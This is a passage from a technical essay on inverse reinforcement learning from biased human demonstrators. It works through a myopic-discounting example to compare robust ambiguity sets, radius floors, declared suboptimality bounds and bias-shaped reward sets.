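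White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, concluded that even when the model is wrong, the estimator has a well-defined limit, which may or may not be the quantity the researcher wants. Similar results hold for Bayesian learners. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior, the learner's probabilities after seeing the data, concentrates on a limited set of parameter values as data accumulate. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that it concentrates near the distributions with the smallest divergence from the true one, and gave the rate.

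These theorems have conditions. Berk's limiting set can contain several values, and the posterior need not converge to any of them. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which the usual assumptions do not guarantee convergence. But the two-option example is an easy case because its log-likelihood is concave in $\theta$. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (2026) covers concave log-likelihoods, including those of misspecified models, without the usual smoothness conditions.

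In the example, the learner's model can reproduce the person's behaviour exactly. It only has to make the later reward look as attractive at a discount factor of 0.95 as it looks to the person at 0.90:

$$0.95^5\,\hat\theta=0.90^5\times 2\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \hat\theta=2\left(\frac{0.90}{0.95}\right)^{5}=1.526 .$$

After 100 typical choices, the learner's 95% interval for $\theta$ runs from about 1.27 to 1.78, which already excludes the true value of 2. After 10,000, it runs from 1.50 to 1.55. Under a wrong model, the interval's width is often wrong too. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) shows that a Bayesian 95% interval can then cover even the closest-fitting parameter far more or far less than 95% of the time. Here only the centre is wrong, and the width is right because the wrong model fits perfectly.

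Villin and colleagues make the same split in recent work on inverse reinforcement learning. They consider a demonstrator whose behaviour fits a reward near the true one, and write the learner's error as $u_k+w$. Here $u_k$ is estimation error, which shrinks with more rounds of demonstrations, and $w$ is the constant difference between the reward that explains the behaviour and the person's own. In the example, $w$ is $1.526-2=-0.474$. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) likewise notes that when the behavioural model is wrong, the fitted reward is still well defined but may not be the person's real one.

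The shrinking statistical radius is a defect only when the learner's behavioural model is wrong. If the learner had assumed a discount factor of 0.90, its estimate would have converged to 2, and a shrinking radius would have been exactly right. The critics' case therefore depends on how often learners have the right model. Skalse and Abate expect the behavioural model always to contain some error, and removing a robust method's protection as data arrive amounts to assuming that this error is zero.

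### What more data cannot settle

Economists call this kind of trouble an identification problem. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, traces the term to a 1949 article by Tjalling Koopmans, who separated two obstacles to learning from data. Statistical problems come from having a finite sample, and they diminish as it grows. Identification problems would remain even if the researcher knew the distribution of the observations exactly, so collecting more of the same kind of data does not reduce them. According to Manski, the only remedies are stronger assumptions or a new kind of data.

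Koopmans's thought experiment can be applied to the myopic person by giving the learner the exact long-run frequency, 59.0%. This frequency establishes only that $\gamma^5\theta=1.181$, which many pairs satisfy: a discount factor of 0.85 with $\theta=2.66$, 0.90 with 2, 0.95 with 1.526, or 0.99 with 1.24. If the discount factor were known only to lie between 0.85 and 0.99, $\theta$ could be anywhere between 1.24 and 2.66, and more choices of the same kind would not narrow that range. The learner in the example gets its tight interval by assuming a discount factor of 0.95.

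Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, argues that identification problems often dominate in practice, and that researchers hide them by adopting assumptions much stronger than they can defend. He calls the result incredible certitude. His 2022 paper adds that Abraham Wald's statistical decision theory, which helped establish worst-case reasoning in statistics, does not justify discarding possibilities because they fall outside a confidence set. Wald judged a decision rule by its performance across every state of the world admitted at the outset. For a learner unsure about human bias, those states would include some where the person is myopic, and a large sample of myopic choices does not rule them out.

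Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans applied the point to inverse reinforcement learning in a 2017 post on misspecified models. They simulate inferences about Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. The learner observes whether she works or relaxes each day and estimates how much she values finishing. One version of the learner assumes she is optimal apart from random noise. Finishing early is slightly better, so an optimal person would do the task on the first day or never. After six days of waiting, this version assigns a very high probability to finishing being worth less to her than the effort. When she does the work on the ninth day, it treats the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it started. The other version allows for hyperbolic discounting and never assigns a high probability to Alice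 not caring.

Six days of data thus made the first learner more confident in a false conclusion. A single surprising action then removed that confidence, but only returned the learner to not knowing the answer. The myopic person in the two-option example never does anything surprising, because the wrong model predicts their choices perfectly.

Demonstrations may also look biased because the records are incomplete. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study datasets that omit something the decision-maker could see. A doctor in intensive care may respond sensibly to a sign that nobody wrote down. The treatment then looks like a mistake, and standard methods infer a misleading reward. More records with the same gap would repeat the error, even though the doctor is not biased.

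### Validating on the same person

Choosing the radius by cross-validation, as Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues did in their simulations, does not account for the bias, because the same myopic person also made the held-out choices.

Suppose the learner scores its predictions by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If it predicts the later reward with probability $q$, its average loss on a large held-out set is

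$$L(q)=-0.590\log q-0.410\log(1-q).$$

This is lowest at $q=0.590$, where it is 0.677. A learner with the true $\theta$ of 2 would predict 74.9% and score 0.738, so validation would select 1.526 instead.

No choice of radius changes this. When a learner minimises the worst-case log loss over a range of frequencies, its best prediction is the frequency in the range closest to 50%, where outcomes are hardest to predict. A radius of 5 points around 59.0% gives a prediction of 54.0%, and the estimate of $\theta$ falls from 1.526 to 1.39. A larger radius worsens the held-out score and moves the estimate further from 2. With plenty of data, cross-validation therefore selects the smallest radius available.

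White's paper also offers formal tests for a wrong model. These tests can help when the fitted model and the data detectably disagree, but in the two-option example the model fits the data exactly. Holding out a different kind of choice, such as one with a longer delay, could reveal that something is wrong. Even then, cross-validation would select the radius that best predicted the myopic answers.

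### Tests on simulated people

Testing whether an inferred reward is correct requires knowing the real one, which nobody does for a human being. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, point out that asking people wouldn't settle it, because their reports may be biased too. They simulated biased people instead, by altering one part at a time of the Bellman update, the step that a standard planner repeats to calculate each state's value. Lowering the discount factor or cutting off planning after a few steps produces myopia. Distorting the transition probabilities produces optimism, pessimism or an illusion of control. Other changes produce loss aversion and hyperbolic discounting.

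Chan and colleagues ran these simulated people through 20 small, randomly generated decision processes, each with 10 states, 2 actions and 64 candidate reward functions. The learner updated its probabilities over the candidates by exact Bayesian inference, so its calculations added no error. They scored it by the log loss on the true reward. A learner that gives all 64 candidates equal probability has a loss of $\log 64$, about 4.16, and one that becomes confident in the wrong candidate has a higher loss.

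When the learner wrongly treated everyone as Boltzmann-rational, the damage was much larger than the differences between biases. The learner could end up worse off than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. Misspecification also hurt in a simulated driving task.

In one example, a simulated person in a five-by-five gridworld plans at most four steps ahead. The grid has two rewards, one positioned above the other. Only the lower one is within four steps, so the person heads for it whatever the upper one is worth. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality interprets this as a choice between the two, and concludes that the lower reward can't be worth much less than the upper one.

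The biased behaviour was informative about the reward. In the driving task, a car that planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same way under all four candidate rewards, and a learner with the correct model gained only 0.004 of a possible 1.39 units of information from watching it. A car that planned three steps ahead behaved differently depending on how much it valued speed, and the learner gained 0.696 units. Chan and colleagues also found that a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than the Boltzmann learner. So a crude model of the bias can help a learner more than further demonstrations interpreted with the wrong model.

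These experiments support the claim that a wrong model ruins the inferred reward. They are less direct evidence about the radius, because the records were at most 30 steps long and the learner had no ambiguity set. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, a later test with similar limits, simulates drivers who overlook certain objects. In one scenario, an optimal driver steers around two patches of ice, while a driver who strongly tends to ignore ice crosses both and risks sliding into parked cars. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the driver saw the ice, and in the experiments it did not reliably recover the behaviour of drivers with limited attention.

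### When imitation is enough

Someone who only wants to reproduce the person's behaviour can accept this argument and still see no problem. In the original choice, five steps ahead, the learner's wrong $\theta$ predicts the correct figure of 59.0%. The learner loses nothing if it only ever faces that choice and only has to do what the person does.

But such a learner hardly needs a reward function, since it could copy the frequencies directly. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, notes that Ng and Russell wanted rewards partly so that an artificial agent could use them to act successfully. Such an agent will meet situations missing from the record. The next table keeps the learner's estimate of 1.526 and changes only the delay.

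| Delay in steps | Myopic person picks the later reward | Learner predicts | Person without the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.2% | 71.1% | 85.8% |
| 5 | 59.0% | 59.0% | 74.9% |
| 10 | 35.3% | 45.7% | 59.7% |
| 20 | 18.0% | 28.8% | 36.2% |

The learner's predictions are exactly right at the delay it was trained on but more than 10 points off at each of the other delays. So the error also affects prediction, which proponents of a statistical radius treat as safe. In a starker example from Steinhardt and Evans, someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that concludes the person enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time, but then predicts that the person will ignore a shortcut to the goal.

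Villin and colleagues prove a more reassuring result, that the learned reward transfers to new dynamics as well as the demonstrator's own mistaken reward does. The result requires a single nearby reward to explain the behaviour throughout. Myopia breaks this condition, because the $\theta$ that fits the person's choices falls from 1.526 at five steps to 1.165 at ten. The false belief from the earlier example, that the later reward arrives only 76.3% of the time, satisfies the condition, because $\theta=1.526$ predicts that person's choices at every delay. The prediction fails only when someone corrects the belief. The person then picks the five-step reward 74.9% of the time, but the learner still predicts 59.0%.

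An assistant that is supposed to choose better than the person faces a harder test. With a true $\theta$ of 2 and a discount factor of 0.95, waiting is worthwhile for delays of up to 13 steps, but the myopic person favours waiting only up to 6. An assistant that estimates $\theta$ at 1.526 and always picks the option it calculates to be better waits up to 8. It therefore improves on the person at delays of 7 and 8 steps but makes the same mistake as the person from 9 to 13. More five-step demonstrations would not correct this, because they would only make the assistant more certain of its estimate.

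## Adding a fixed minimum to the radius

The simplest repair is to stop the radius from shrinking to zero. The learner keeps the statistical radius $r_N$ and adds a constant $c$, called a floor:

$$\text{total radius}=r_N+c .$$

Suppose the floor $c$ is at least $D$, the distance between the person's long-run behaviour and the unbiased counterpart. With the stated confidence, the observed distribution lies within $r_N$ of the long-run behaviour, so by the triangle inequality it lies within $r_N + c$ of the counterpart. The ball therefore covers the counterpart with at least that confidence at every sample size. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues used their measurement-noise term $\varepsilon_0$ in the same way in the same proof.

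In the two-option example, the floor has to be at least 0.160, or 16.0 percentage points. With that floor, the total radius after 10,000 choices is 17.4 points, of which only 1.4 come from sampling error. The ambiguity set then contains the counterpart, but also many other distributions.

### Separate allowances for three kinds of error

A fixed minimum radius needs a definition of distance and a reason for its size. In *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions*, Bennouna and Van Parys (2022) approach both through the errors the learner wants protection from. They identify sampling error, noise and corruption as three reasons why a decision that looks good on past data can later perform worse than expected. Sampling error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ as the number of records $N$ grows. Noise shifts every record by a limited amount, and corruption replaces a small fraction of the records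 with data that may carry no information. Noise and corruption do not shrink with more records, so the allowances for them must remain.

The learner describes the noise by a set $\mathcal N$ of possible shifts and the corruption by a fraction $\alpha$. (Here $\alpha$ is a share of the data, not an error probability.) One distance handles both:

$$\mathrm{LP}_{\mathcal N}(\mu,\nu)=\inf_{\kappa}\;\Pr_{(\xi,\xi')\sim\kappa}\big(\xi-\xi'\notin\mathcal N\big),$$

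where $\kappa$ again ranges over transport plans between the two distributions. In the sand picture, moving a grain by a shift in $\mathcal N$ is free, and moving it any further costs the same however far it goes. The distance is a variant of the Lévy-Prokhorov metric from probability theory. If $\mathcal N$ contains only zero, it is the total variation distance.

With unlimited data, Bennouna and Van Parys show, the distributions closer than $\alpha$ to the observed one are exactly those that could be the truth when the noise stays in $\mathcal N$ and the corrupted share is below $\alpha$. They also give a formula for the worst-case loss over this set:

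$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CVaR}^{\alpha}\big(\ell^{\mathcal N}\big)+\alpha\,\max_{\xi}\ell(x,\xi).$$

Here $\ell^{\mathcal N}$ is the loss on a record after the most harmful permitted shift, and CVaR, the conditional value-at-risk, is the average of that loss over the worst $1-\alpha$ share of the records. It is as if an adversary replaced each of the lowest-loss records, a fraction $\alpha$ of the total, with the worst possible record, then shifted all the others as harmfully as the noise allows.

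To add sampling error, they use the Kullback-Leibler divergence with a limit $r$. The combined ambiguity set is

$$\mathcal P=\big\{P':\ \mathrm{LP}_{\mathcal N}(\hat P_N,Q)\le\alpha\ \text{ and }\ \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P')\le r\ \text{ for some } Q\big\}.$$

The definition works backward through the steps that produced the data. The Lévy-Prokhorov condition requires that noise and corruption could have turned a clean sample $Q$ into the observed records $\hat P_N$. The Kullback-Leibler condition requires that a distribution $P'$ could have produced $Q$.

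Their guarantee covers every candidate $x$ at once, including the one the learner ends up choosing. The probability that any candidate's true expected loss exceeds its worst-case loss over the set is at most

$$\exp\big(-rN+O(1)\big).$$

To hold this probability at, say, 5%, the learner can shrink $r$ in proportion to $1/N$ while keeping $\mathcal N$ and $\alpha$ fixed. For two options, a divergence of order $1/N$ corresponds to a difference in frequency of order $1/\sqrt N$. The set therefore behaves like a ball whose radius is a shrinking statistical term plus a fixed minimum.

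A further theorem shows that no method can keep this guarantee and be less cautious. Any other method with the same guarantee, for every true distribution and every permitted corruption, must report a worst-case loss at least as high for every candidate and every dataset. The theorem assumes a continuous, bounded loss, positive $\alpha$ and $r$, and a noise set with some room around zero. But the guarantee covers corruption in every direction, including directions in which people never err, so a learner that knows the direction of a bias could be less cautious.

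### Whether a bias is a small corrupted fraction

Bennouna and Van Parys consider data-collection mistakes and fake records in an otherwise sound dataset. A myopic person, by contrast, applies the wrong discount factor to every choice. If $\alpha$ had to count every choice the bias influenced, it would be 1. The set would then contain every distribution and be vacuous in the strong sense that nearly every reward remains possible.

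The theorems require less than that, because only the records that would have to change count. Changing 16.0% of the myopic person's choices from "now" to "later" turns the observed pattern into the counterpart's, so an $\alpha$ slightly above 0.16 is enough, even though the bias influenced every choice.

This works only because the person's behaviour is noisy. The commuter with the false belief about the motorway takes the slower road every day, but would take the motorway every day without that belief. Every record would have to change, so $\alpha$ is 1 again. The value of $\alpha$ also depends on what counts as a record. If each record in the two-option example is a run of ten choices, the share that would have to change rises from 16% to 42%, and it approaches 100% as the runs get longer.

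For behaviour measured on a scale, the noise set may suit a bias better. If someone saves 8% of every month's pay but would save 10% without the bias, every record is off by two percentage points. A noise set that reaches two points in each direction covers that gap without treating any records as corrupted. Bennouna and Van Parys do not require the noise to be random or to average out. But a choice between two options can't shift by a small amount, so in that case $\alpha$ alone has to cover the bias.

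The main guarantee assumes an adversary who edits the records after sampling, whereas a bias changes the distribution before the choices are sampled. Bennouna and Van Parys treat this case separately by applying the two conditions in the opposite order. The resulting guarantee is weaker because it holds only as the sample grows, and for each candidate separately. They do not prove that this second set is the least cautious possible.

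They tested the main method on portfolios of 100 stocks, choosing its parameters by validation on held-out days. Across ten trials it earned an average test return of 0.95%, compared with −0.08% for a Wasserstein ball and −1.09% for a Kullback-Leibler ball. Some parameter settings did worse than the competing methods. Validation could guide the choice of parameters because it measured returns, which were what the investor cared about. With plenty of held-out choices from a myopic person, validation would favour an $\alpha$ of zero.

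### Older ways to keep some doubt

Statisticians have long made fixed allowances for bad data. In the contamination model associated with Peter Huber, a share $1-\epsilon$ of the observations comes from the distribution of interest and a share $\epsilon$ from anywhere. The myopic person fits this model if $\epsilon$ is at least 0.213. At that minimum, the record looks as if the person had acted without bias 78.7% of the time and taken the immediate reward the rest of the time. Methods in Huber's tradition try to identify the bad observations and reduce their influence, which would not help here because an impatient choice of the immediate reward looks the same in the record as any other.

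Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, build the same kind of doubt into Bayesian learning. They imagine ideal data that follow the model exactly, of which the recorded data are a slightly corrupted version. Instead of treating the record as exact, the learner conditions on the ideal data lying within some distance of it. The size of that distance is uncertain too. If it has an exponential distribution with mean $1/a$ and relative entropy (another name for the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures the distance, the result is close to an ordinary posterior in which the $N$ observations count for only

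$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{1/N+1/a}.$$

This number never exceeds $a$, however large $N$ becomes. In their illustration, a laboratory tests whether an experiment succeeds exactly half the time and wants to tolerate corruption of about two percentage points, which gives $a=1{,}250$. If the recorded success rate is really 51%, the ordinary posterior eventually rejects one half, but the coarsened posterior still favours it. At 56%, well beyond the tolerance, both reject one half once there is enough data.

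The method becomes very cautious when applied to the myopic person. The relative entropy between the 59.0% and the 74.9% is 0.061. An expected tolerance of that size gives an $a$ of about 16, so a million recorded choices would count only as much as 16. With a flat prior, the 95% interval for $\theta$ would run from about 0.9 to 2.2. This range includes the true value of 2, but also values for which the assistant should take the immediate reward.

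### A declared bound for each demonstrator

A floor can also apply to rewards instead of behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) considers several demonstrators, none of whom need be optimal. Each demonstrator $k$ has a declared bound $\varepsilon_k$ on how far they fall short of the best possible behaviour. A reward function stays in the feasible reward set if, under that reward, no demonstrator $k$ falls short by more than $\varepsilon_k$.

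They describe behaviour by its occupancy measure $d$, the discounted share of time spent on each combination of state and action. They also scale rewards so that they are never negative and sum to 1. A demonstrator then earns $r^\top d_k$, and the condition is

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(r,d_k)=\max_{d}\,r^\top d-r^\top d_k\;\le\;\varepsilon_k\qquad\text{for every }k .$$

The maximum over all possible behaviour makes this awkward to check directly. Linear programming removes it. A reward satisfies the condition exactly when there are numbers $v(s)$, one for each state, such that

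$$v(s)\;\ge\; r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\qquad\text{for all } s,a,$$

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu_0(s)\,v(s)-r^\top d_k\;\le\;\varepsilon_k\qquad\text{for every }k,$$

where $\mu_0$ gives the probability of starting in each state. The upper line forces $v(s)$ to be at least as high as the best value attainable from state $s$. The lower line then limits the difference between the best attainable return and what each demonstrator earned. Both are linear in $r$ and $v$, so standard software can search the set.

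Like any fixed minimum, $\varepsilon_k$ does not shrink with more records from the same demonstrator. A new demonstrator adds a constraint, which can only remove rewards from the set. By Theorem 3.5, the set becomes strictly smaller if the new demonstrator's declared bound is below $q/m$, where $m$ is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and $q$ is the share of time the new demonstrator spends on other pairs. The proof uses a reward that assigns $1/m$ to each pair the earlier demonstrators visited and zero to all others. The earlier demonstrators are all optimal under this reward, but the new one falls short of optimal by $q/m$, so a declared bound below $q/m$ excludes it. With 50 visited pairs and 20% of the time spent on new ones, the condition requires a bound below 0.004.

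Two more theorems say how close the set comes to the rewards that make the truly optimal behaviour $d^\star$ optimal. Define the gap as the most by which $d^\star$ can fall short under any reward left in the set. Theorem 3.6 limits it by

$$\text{Gap}\;\le\;\min_{(d,\varepsilon)}\big\{\|d-d^\star\|_1+\varepsilon\big\},$$

where $(d,\varepsilon)$ ranges over weighted averages of the demonstrators and their bounds. Every remaining reward rates such an average as at most $\varepsilon$ short of the best. Moving from the average to $d^\star$ changes the return by at most the distance between them, since no single reward exceeds 1. This limit is small only if some mixture of demonstrators is close to optimal and the declared bounds are small as well.

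Theorem 3.7 does not need a near-optimal demonstrator. Take any wrong reward $\tilde r$ under which $d^\star$ falls short by more than $\delta$. The theorem requires a reward $r'$ that does make $d^\star$ optimal, and a demonstrator $k$, for which

$$(\tilde r-r')^\top(d^\star-d_k)>0\quad\text{and}\quad \varepsilon_k-\delta\le\mathrm{SubOpt}(r',d_k)\le\varepsilon_k .$$

Under $r'$, demonstrator $k$ is already close to the declared bound. Switching to $\tilde r$ increases the advantage of $d^\star$ over that demonstrator, which violates the bound and excludes $\tilde r$ from the set. If this happens for every such $\tilde r$, the gap is at most $\delta$. The condition also limits how much the bound can be raised for safety, because a bound that is too large leaves slack that can allow wrong rewards to remain in the set.

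### Twenty demonstrators who each know one portal

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that each lead from one cell to another. Each simulated demonstrator knew about only one portal and planned as if the other 19 did not exist, so it held a false belief about the transitions. The researchers recorded 100 trajectories of 40 steps from each demonstrator and declared a bound of 0.1 for all of them. They compared the method with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that treats demonstrators as noisily rational and fits one reward to their pooled behaviour. The score is how far the truly optimal behaviour falls short of the optimum under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

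| Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Declared bounds | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Pooling barely helps because it treats what most demonstrators do as evidence of what is good, and 19 out of 20 demonstrators do the wrong thing at any given portal. Kim and colleagues prove that the problem can be arbitrarily bad. In their construction, one demonstrator nearly always picks the better of two options, while a crowd of others always picks the worse one. A large enough crowd makes the maximum entropy method rank the worse option higher. The declared bounds prevent this because a bound of 1 on each member of the crowd imposes no constraint.

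The pattern was similar for a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on arithmetic tasks with five demonstrators who each knew one tool. With all five demonstrators, the learned scores ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 75.2% of the time. The maximum entropy method averaged 32.3% across the different numbers of demonstrators.

These are the most encouraging results for any kind of floor, but the demonstrators' errors differed from one another. If all 20 had known the same portal, they would have behaved alike, and each would have added the same constraint. Similarly, 20 demonstrators with the same myopia teach the learner little more than one does.

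### When a declared bound is too small

All three theorems assume what Kim and colleagues call dataset consistency, which means that the declared bounds must not exclude any of the rewards the learner is trying to recover. A bound that is too small may exclude the true reward from the set. Adding demonstrators cannot bring it back, because their constraints only remove rewards.

The two-option example shows how this can happen unnoticed. If we keep the immediate reward at 1 instead of rescaling it, and judge the myopic person by the true $\theta$ of 2 and a discount factor of 0.95, waiting is worth 1.548. Each choice of the immediate unit therefore gives up 0.548. The person makes that choice 41.0% of the time, losing an average of 0.225 per choice. The unbiased counterpart would still lose 0.137 through noise. The declared bound must therefore be at least 0.225 to cover both noise and myopia.

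If someone declares 0.1 instead, the set contains every $\theta$ from 1.07 to 1.61. It excludes the true value, but it isn't empty, and nothing in the data reveals the mistake. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the true bounds may be unknown, and suggest starting with generous values and lowering them while monitoring validation performance and constraint violations. In this example, lowering the bound to zero would not empty the set.

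### Covering the counterpart or deciding the choice

A ball around behaviour must also be small enough to be useful. With unlimited data and a floor of 0.160, the ambiguity set in the two-option example contains every frequency from 43.0% to 74.9%. At the learner's discount factor of 0.95, these correspond to $\theta$ from 1.11 to 2.00. The assistant's threshold of 1.292 lies inside this range, so the set doesn't determine the choice, although it still rules out many rewards.

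Every reward in the set favours waiting only if the lowest frequency stays above 50%. This requires a floor below 0.0895, the distance from the observed 59.0% to 50%. Covering the counterpart requires a floor of at least 0.160, so no symmetric floor can cover it and also keep every reward in favour of waiting.

Collecting more choices cannot help, because this calculation already assumes unlimited data. Replacing the hard boundary with a smooth one does not help either. *Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* (2023) studies a version of Miller and Dunson's likelihood with a fixed tolerance measured in total variation. With a tolerance of 0.16 and many choices, this likelihood would be almost flat between 1.11 and 2.00 and almost zero elsewhere.

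Whether the conflict arises depends on how strong the bias is and how close the decision is. The next table shows this for people with different discount factors and the same true $\theta$ of 2.

| Person's discount factor | Floor needed to cover the counterpart | Floor must stay below this to decide | Can one floor do both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.031 | 0.218 | Yes |
| 0.92 | 0.095 | 0.154 | Yes |
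| 0.90 | 0.160 | 0.0895 | No |
| 0.85 | 0.305 | 0.056 | No |

A suitable floor can cover the counterpart and still let the assistant act only when the discount factor is above about 0.911. The ordinary estimate already gives the right decision for people above that threshold, so the floor adds a justified guarantee without changing what the assistant does. In the last row, a floor below 0.056 lets the assistant choose, but it wrongly chooses the immediate reward.

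Covering the counterpart also does not move the learner's estimate towards it. With a floor of 0.160, a learner that minimises the worst-case log loss predicts 50%, and its estimate of $\theta$ falls from 1.526 to 1.292, further from the true value of 2. An assistant using this estimate would see no benefit in waiting more than five steps, although the myopic person favours waiting for up to six.

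### Rewards under which nothing matters

The feasible reward set of Kim and colleagues also has a vacuity problem. A reward that is the same everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, so it satisfies every declared bound, even a bound of zero. In the two-option example, the equivalent is a $\theta$ of 1.292, which makes the two options equally good and so stays in the set whatever the bound. Because a program that searches the set may return such a reward, Kim and colleagues propose several remedies.

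One remedy is to tighten the first condition of the linear program for actions that no demonstrator took, requiring $v(s)$ to exceed the right-hand side by at least a margin $\delta$. Any behaviour that spends a share $q$ of its time on such actions then falls short by at least $\delta q-\min_k\varepsilon_k$. Under a constant reward no behaviour falls short, so the margin removes that reward only if $\delta q$ exceeds the smallest declared bound for some possible behaviour. The remedy has no effect in the two-option example, because the person has tried both options. It can also do harm if a shared bias is why nobody took an action.

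Another remedy uses comparisons between demonstrators. If one demonstrator is known to outperform another by at least a certain amount, every reward in the set must rate the first higher by at least that much. These differences add up along a chain of comparisons, so a few can force a substantial gap between good and bad behaviour. The comparisons add information about quality that the demonstrations alone don't contain.

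The learner can choose the reward in the set under which the average demonstrator beats a baseline by the most. The baseline is behavior known or assumed to be much worse than the demonstrators', such as acting at random. Kim and colleagues used this rule in the grid experiment, so the good scores there reflect both the bounds and the selection rule.

For the myopic person, who waits more often than a coin toss would, the rule picks the largest $\theta$ in the set. This is exactly 2 with a declared bound of 0.225, 1.61 with a bound of 0.1, and 2.55 with a bound of 0.4, so the accuracy comes entirely from the declared bound. If the person's discount factor is 0.85, the rule goes wrong even with a correct bound. That person waits only 44.4% of the time and does worse than the random baseline, so the rule picks the smallest $\theta$ in the set, 0.41.

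### Acting on a wide set

A learner may have to act while several rewards remain possible. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing approaches into three groups. Best-case methods pick any one of these rewards and plan for it, which works if the guess is right. Worst-case methods compare each policy with the best one for each reward and choose the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. Average-case methods give each reward a weight and minimise the average shortfall.

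The worst-case rule needs a limit on the size of rewards, because otherwise the largest shortfall would be infinite for every policy. Lazzati and Metelli object that the choice of limit is arbitrary and that the rule can be too cautious and hard to compute. The average rule is easier to compute because the best policy's reward does not depend on which policy the learner picks, so minimising the average shortfall is the same as planning for the average reward.

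Applied to the range from 1.11 to 2.00, these rules give definite advice in most cases:

| Rule | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | Either | Each option is best for some $\theta$ in the range |
| Smallest worst-case shortfall | Wait | Waiting loses at most 0.14, taking the unit now up to 0.55 |
| Smallest average shortfall, equal weights | Wait | The average $\theta$ of 1.55 makes waiting worth 1.20 |

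If the worst-case rule can randomise, it waits about 79% of the time. A rule that maximises the lowest possible reward would take the immediate unit, because that is certain to be worth 1, while waiting could be worth as little as 0.86.

An undecided set therefore doesn't prevent a good decision. However, the two rules that recommend waiting would also recommend it without a floor. In this example, with any symmetric range around the observed frequency, both rules favour the option that the person picks more than half the time. For the person with a discount factor of 0.85, a floor of 0.305 covers the counterpart, but both rules still choose the immediate reward.

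Lazzati and Metelli arrive at something similar from another direction. They show that equal weights on all rewards within a box favour some policies over others, and they design weights that avoid this. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator whose behaviour reaches every state, the average reward of an action, after rescaling, is then

$$r(s,a)=\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\max_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)},$$

where $\pi$ is the demonstrator's policy. The highest reward goes to the most common action, and in their simulations the resulting behaviour largely replays the demonstrator's. In the original environment, this is optimal under the true reward if the behavioural model is right. With a biased demonstrator, it can replay the bias.

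### What a floor costs when there is no bias

A fixed minimum radius makes the learner permanently less precise, whether or not the person is biased. Miller and Dunson give this as the main disadvantage of their method, whose posterior is too spread out when the data are cleaner than expected.

Even a small minimum radius noticeably increases the worst-case expected loss. Papamichalis, Ruane and colleagues (2026), in *Decision—Theoretic Robustness for Network Models*, study decisions based on statistical models of networks, such as connections in the brain. They let the learner's posterior vary within a small Kullback-Leibler ball of radius $C$ and calculate how much the worst-case expected loss increases. For squared loss, the increase is proportional to $\sqrt C$ when $C$ is small, so a ball with a hundredth of the radius still produces a tenth of the increase. If the minimum is expressed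 as a difference in frequency, the increase is roughly proportional to the minimum, because the divergence grows with the square of that difference.

In the two-option example, consider a person whose discount factor really is 0.95. This person picks the later reward 74.9% of the time, and with enough data a learner without a floor would find the true $\theta$ of 2. A floor of 0.160 leaves every frequency from 59.0% to 90.9% in the set, and every $\theta$ from 1.53 to 2.78. All of these values still favour waiting at five steps. But minimising the worst-case log loss gives an estimate of 1.526, the same wrong value that a learner without a floor infers from the myopic person. An assistant that relies on this estimate waits at most 8 steps on behalf of someone who is better off waiting up to 13.

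## Shaping the set around known human biases

The second repair replaces the symmetric ball with a set built from named biases. Myopia, for example, can only make a person wait less often than they otherwise would, but a ball with a radius floor of 0.160 around the myopic person's behaviour guards just as much against someone who waits too often.

### Building the set from biased planners

The designer starts with a family $\mathcal B$ of planners. Each planner $b$ turns a reward function $R$ into long-run behaviour $f_b(R)$, and $f_0(R)$ is what a planner with no bias would do with the same reward. After $N$ choices, a reward function stays in the feasible reward set if at least one planner in the family, given that reward, would behave within the statistical radius of the observations:

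$$\mathcal R_N=\big\{R:\ d\big(f_b(R),\hat P_N\big)\le r_N\ \text{ for some } b\in\mathcal B\big\}.$$

The bias-shaped set contains the unbiased behaviour that goes with each of these rewards:

$$\mathcal S_N=\big\{f_0(R):\ R\in\mathcal R_N\big\}.$$

Coverage holds with the stated confidence if the family contains the person's actual bias $b$. The person's long-run behaviour is then $f_b(R)$, where $R$ is the true reward, and with that confidence the observed distribution lies within $r_N$ of it. When it does, $R$ is in $\mathcal R_N$ and the unbiased counterpart is in $\mathcal S_N$. As data accumulate, $r_N$ shrinks to zero, but $\mathcal S_N$ does not shrink to the observed behaviour, because different planners can still explain that behaviour with different rewards.

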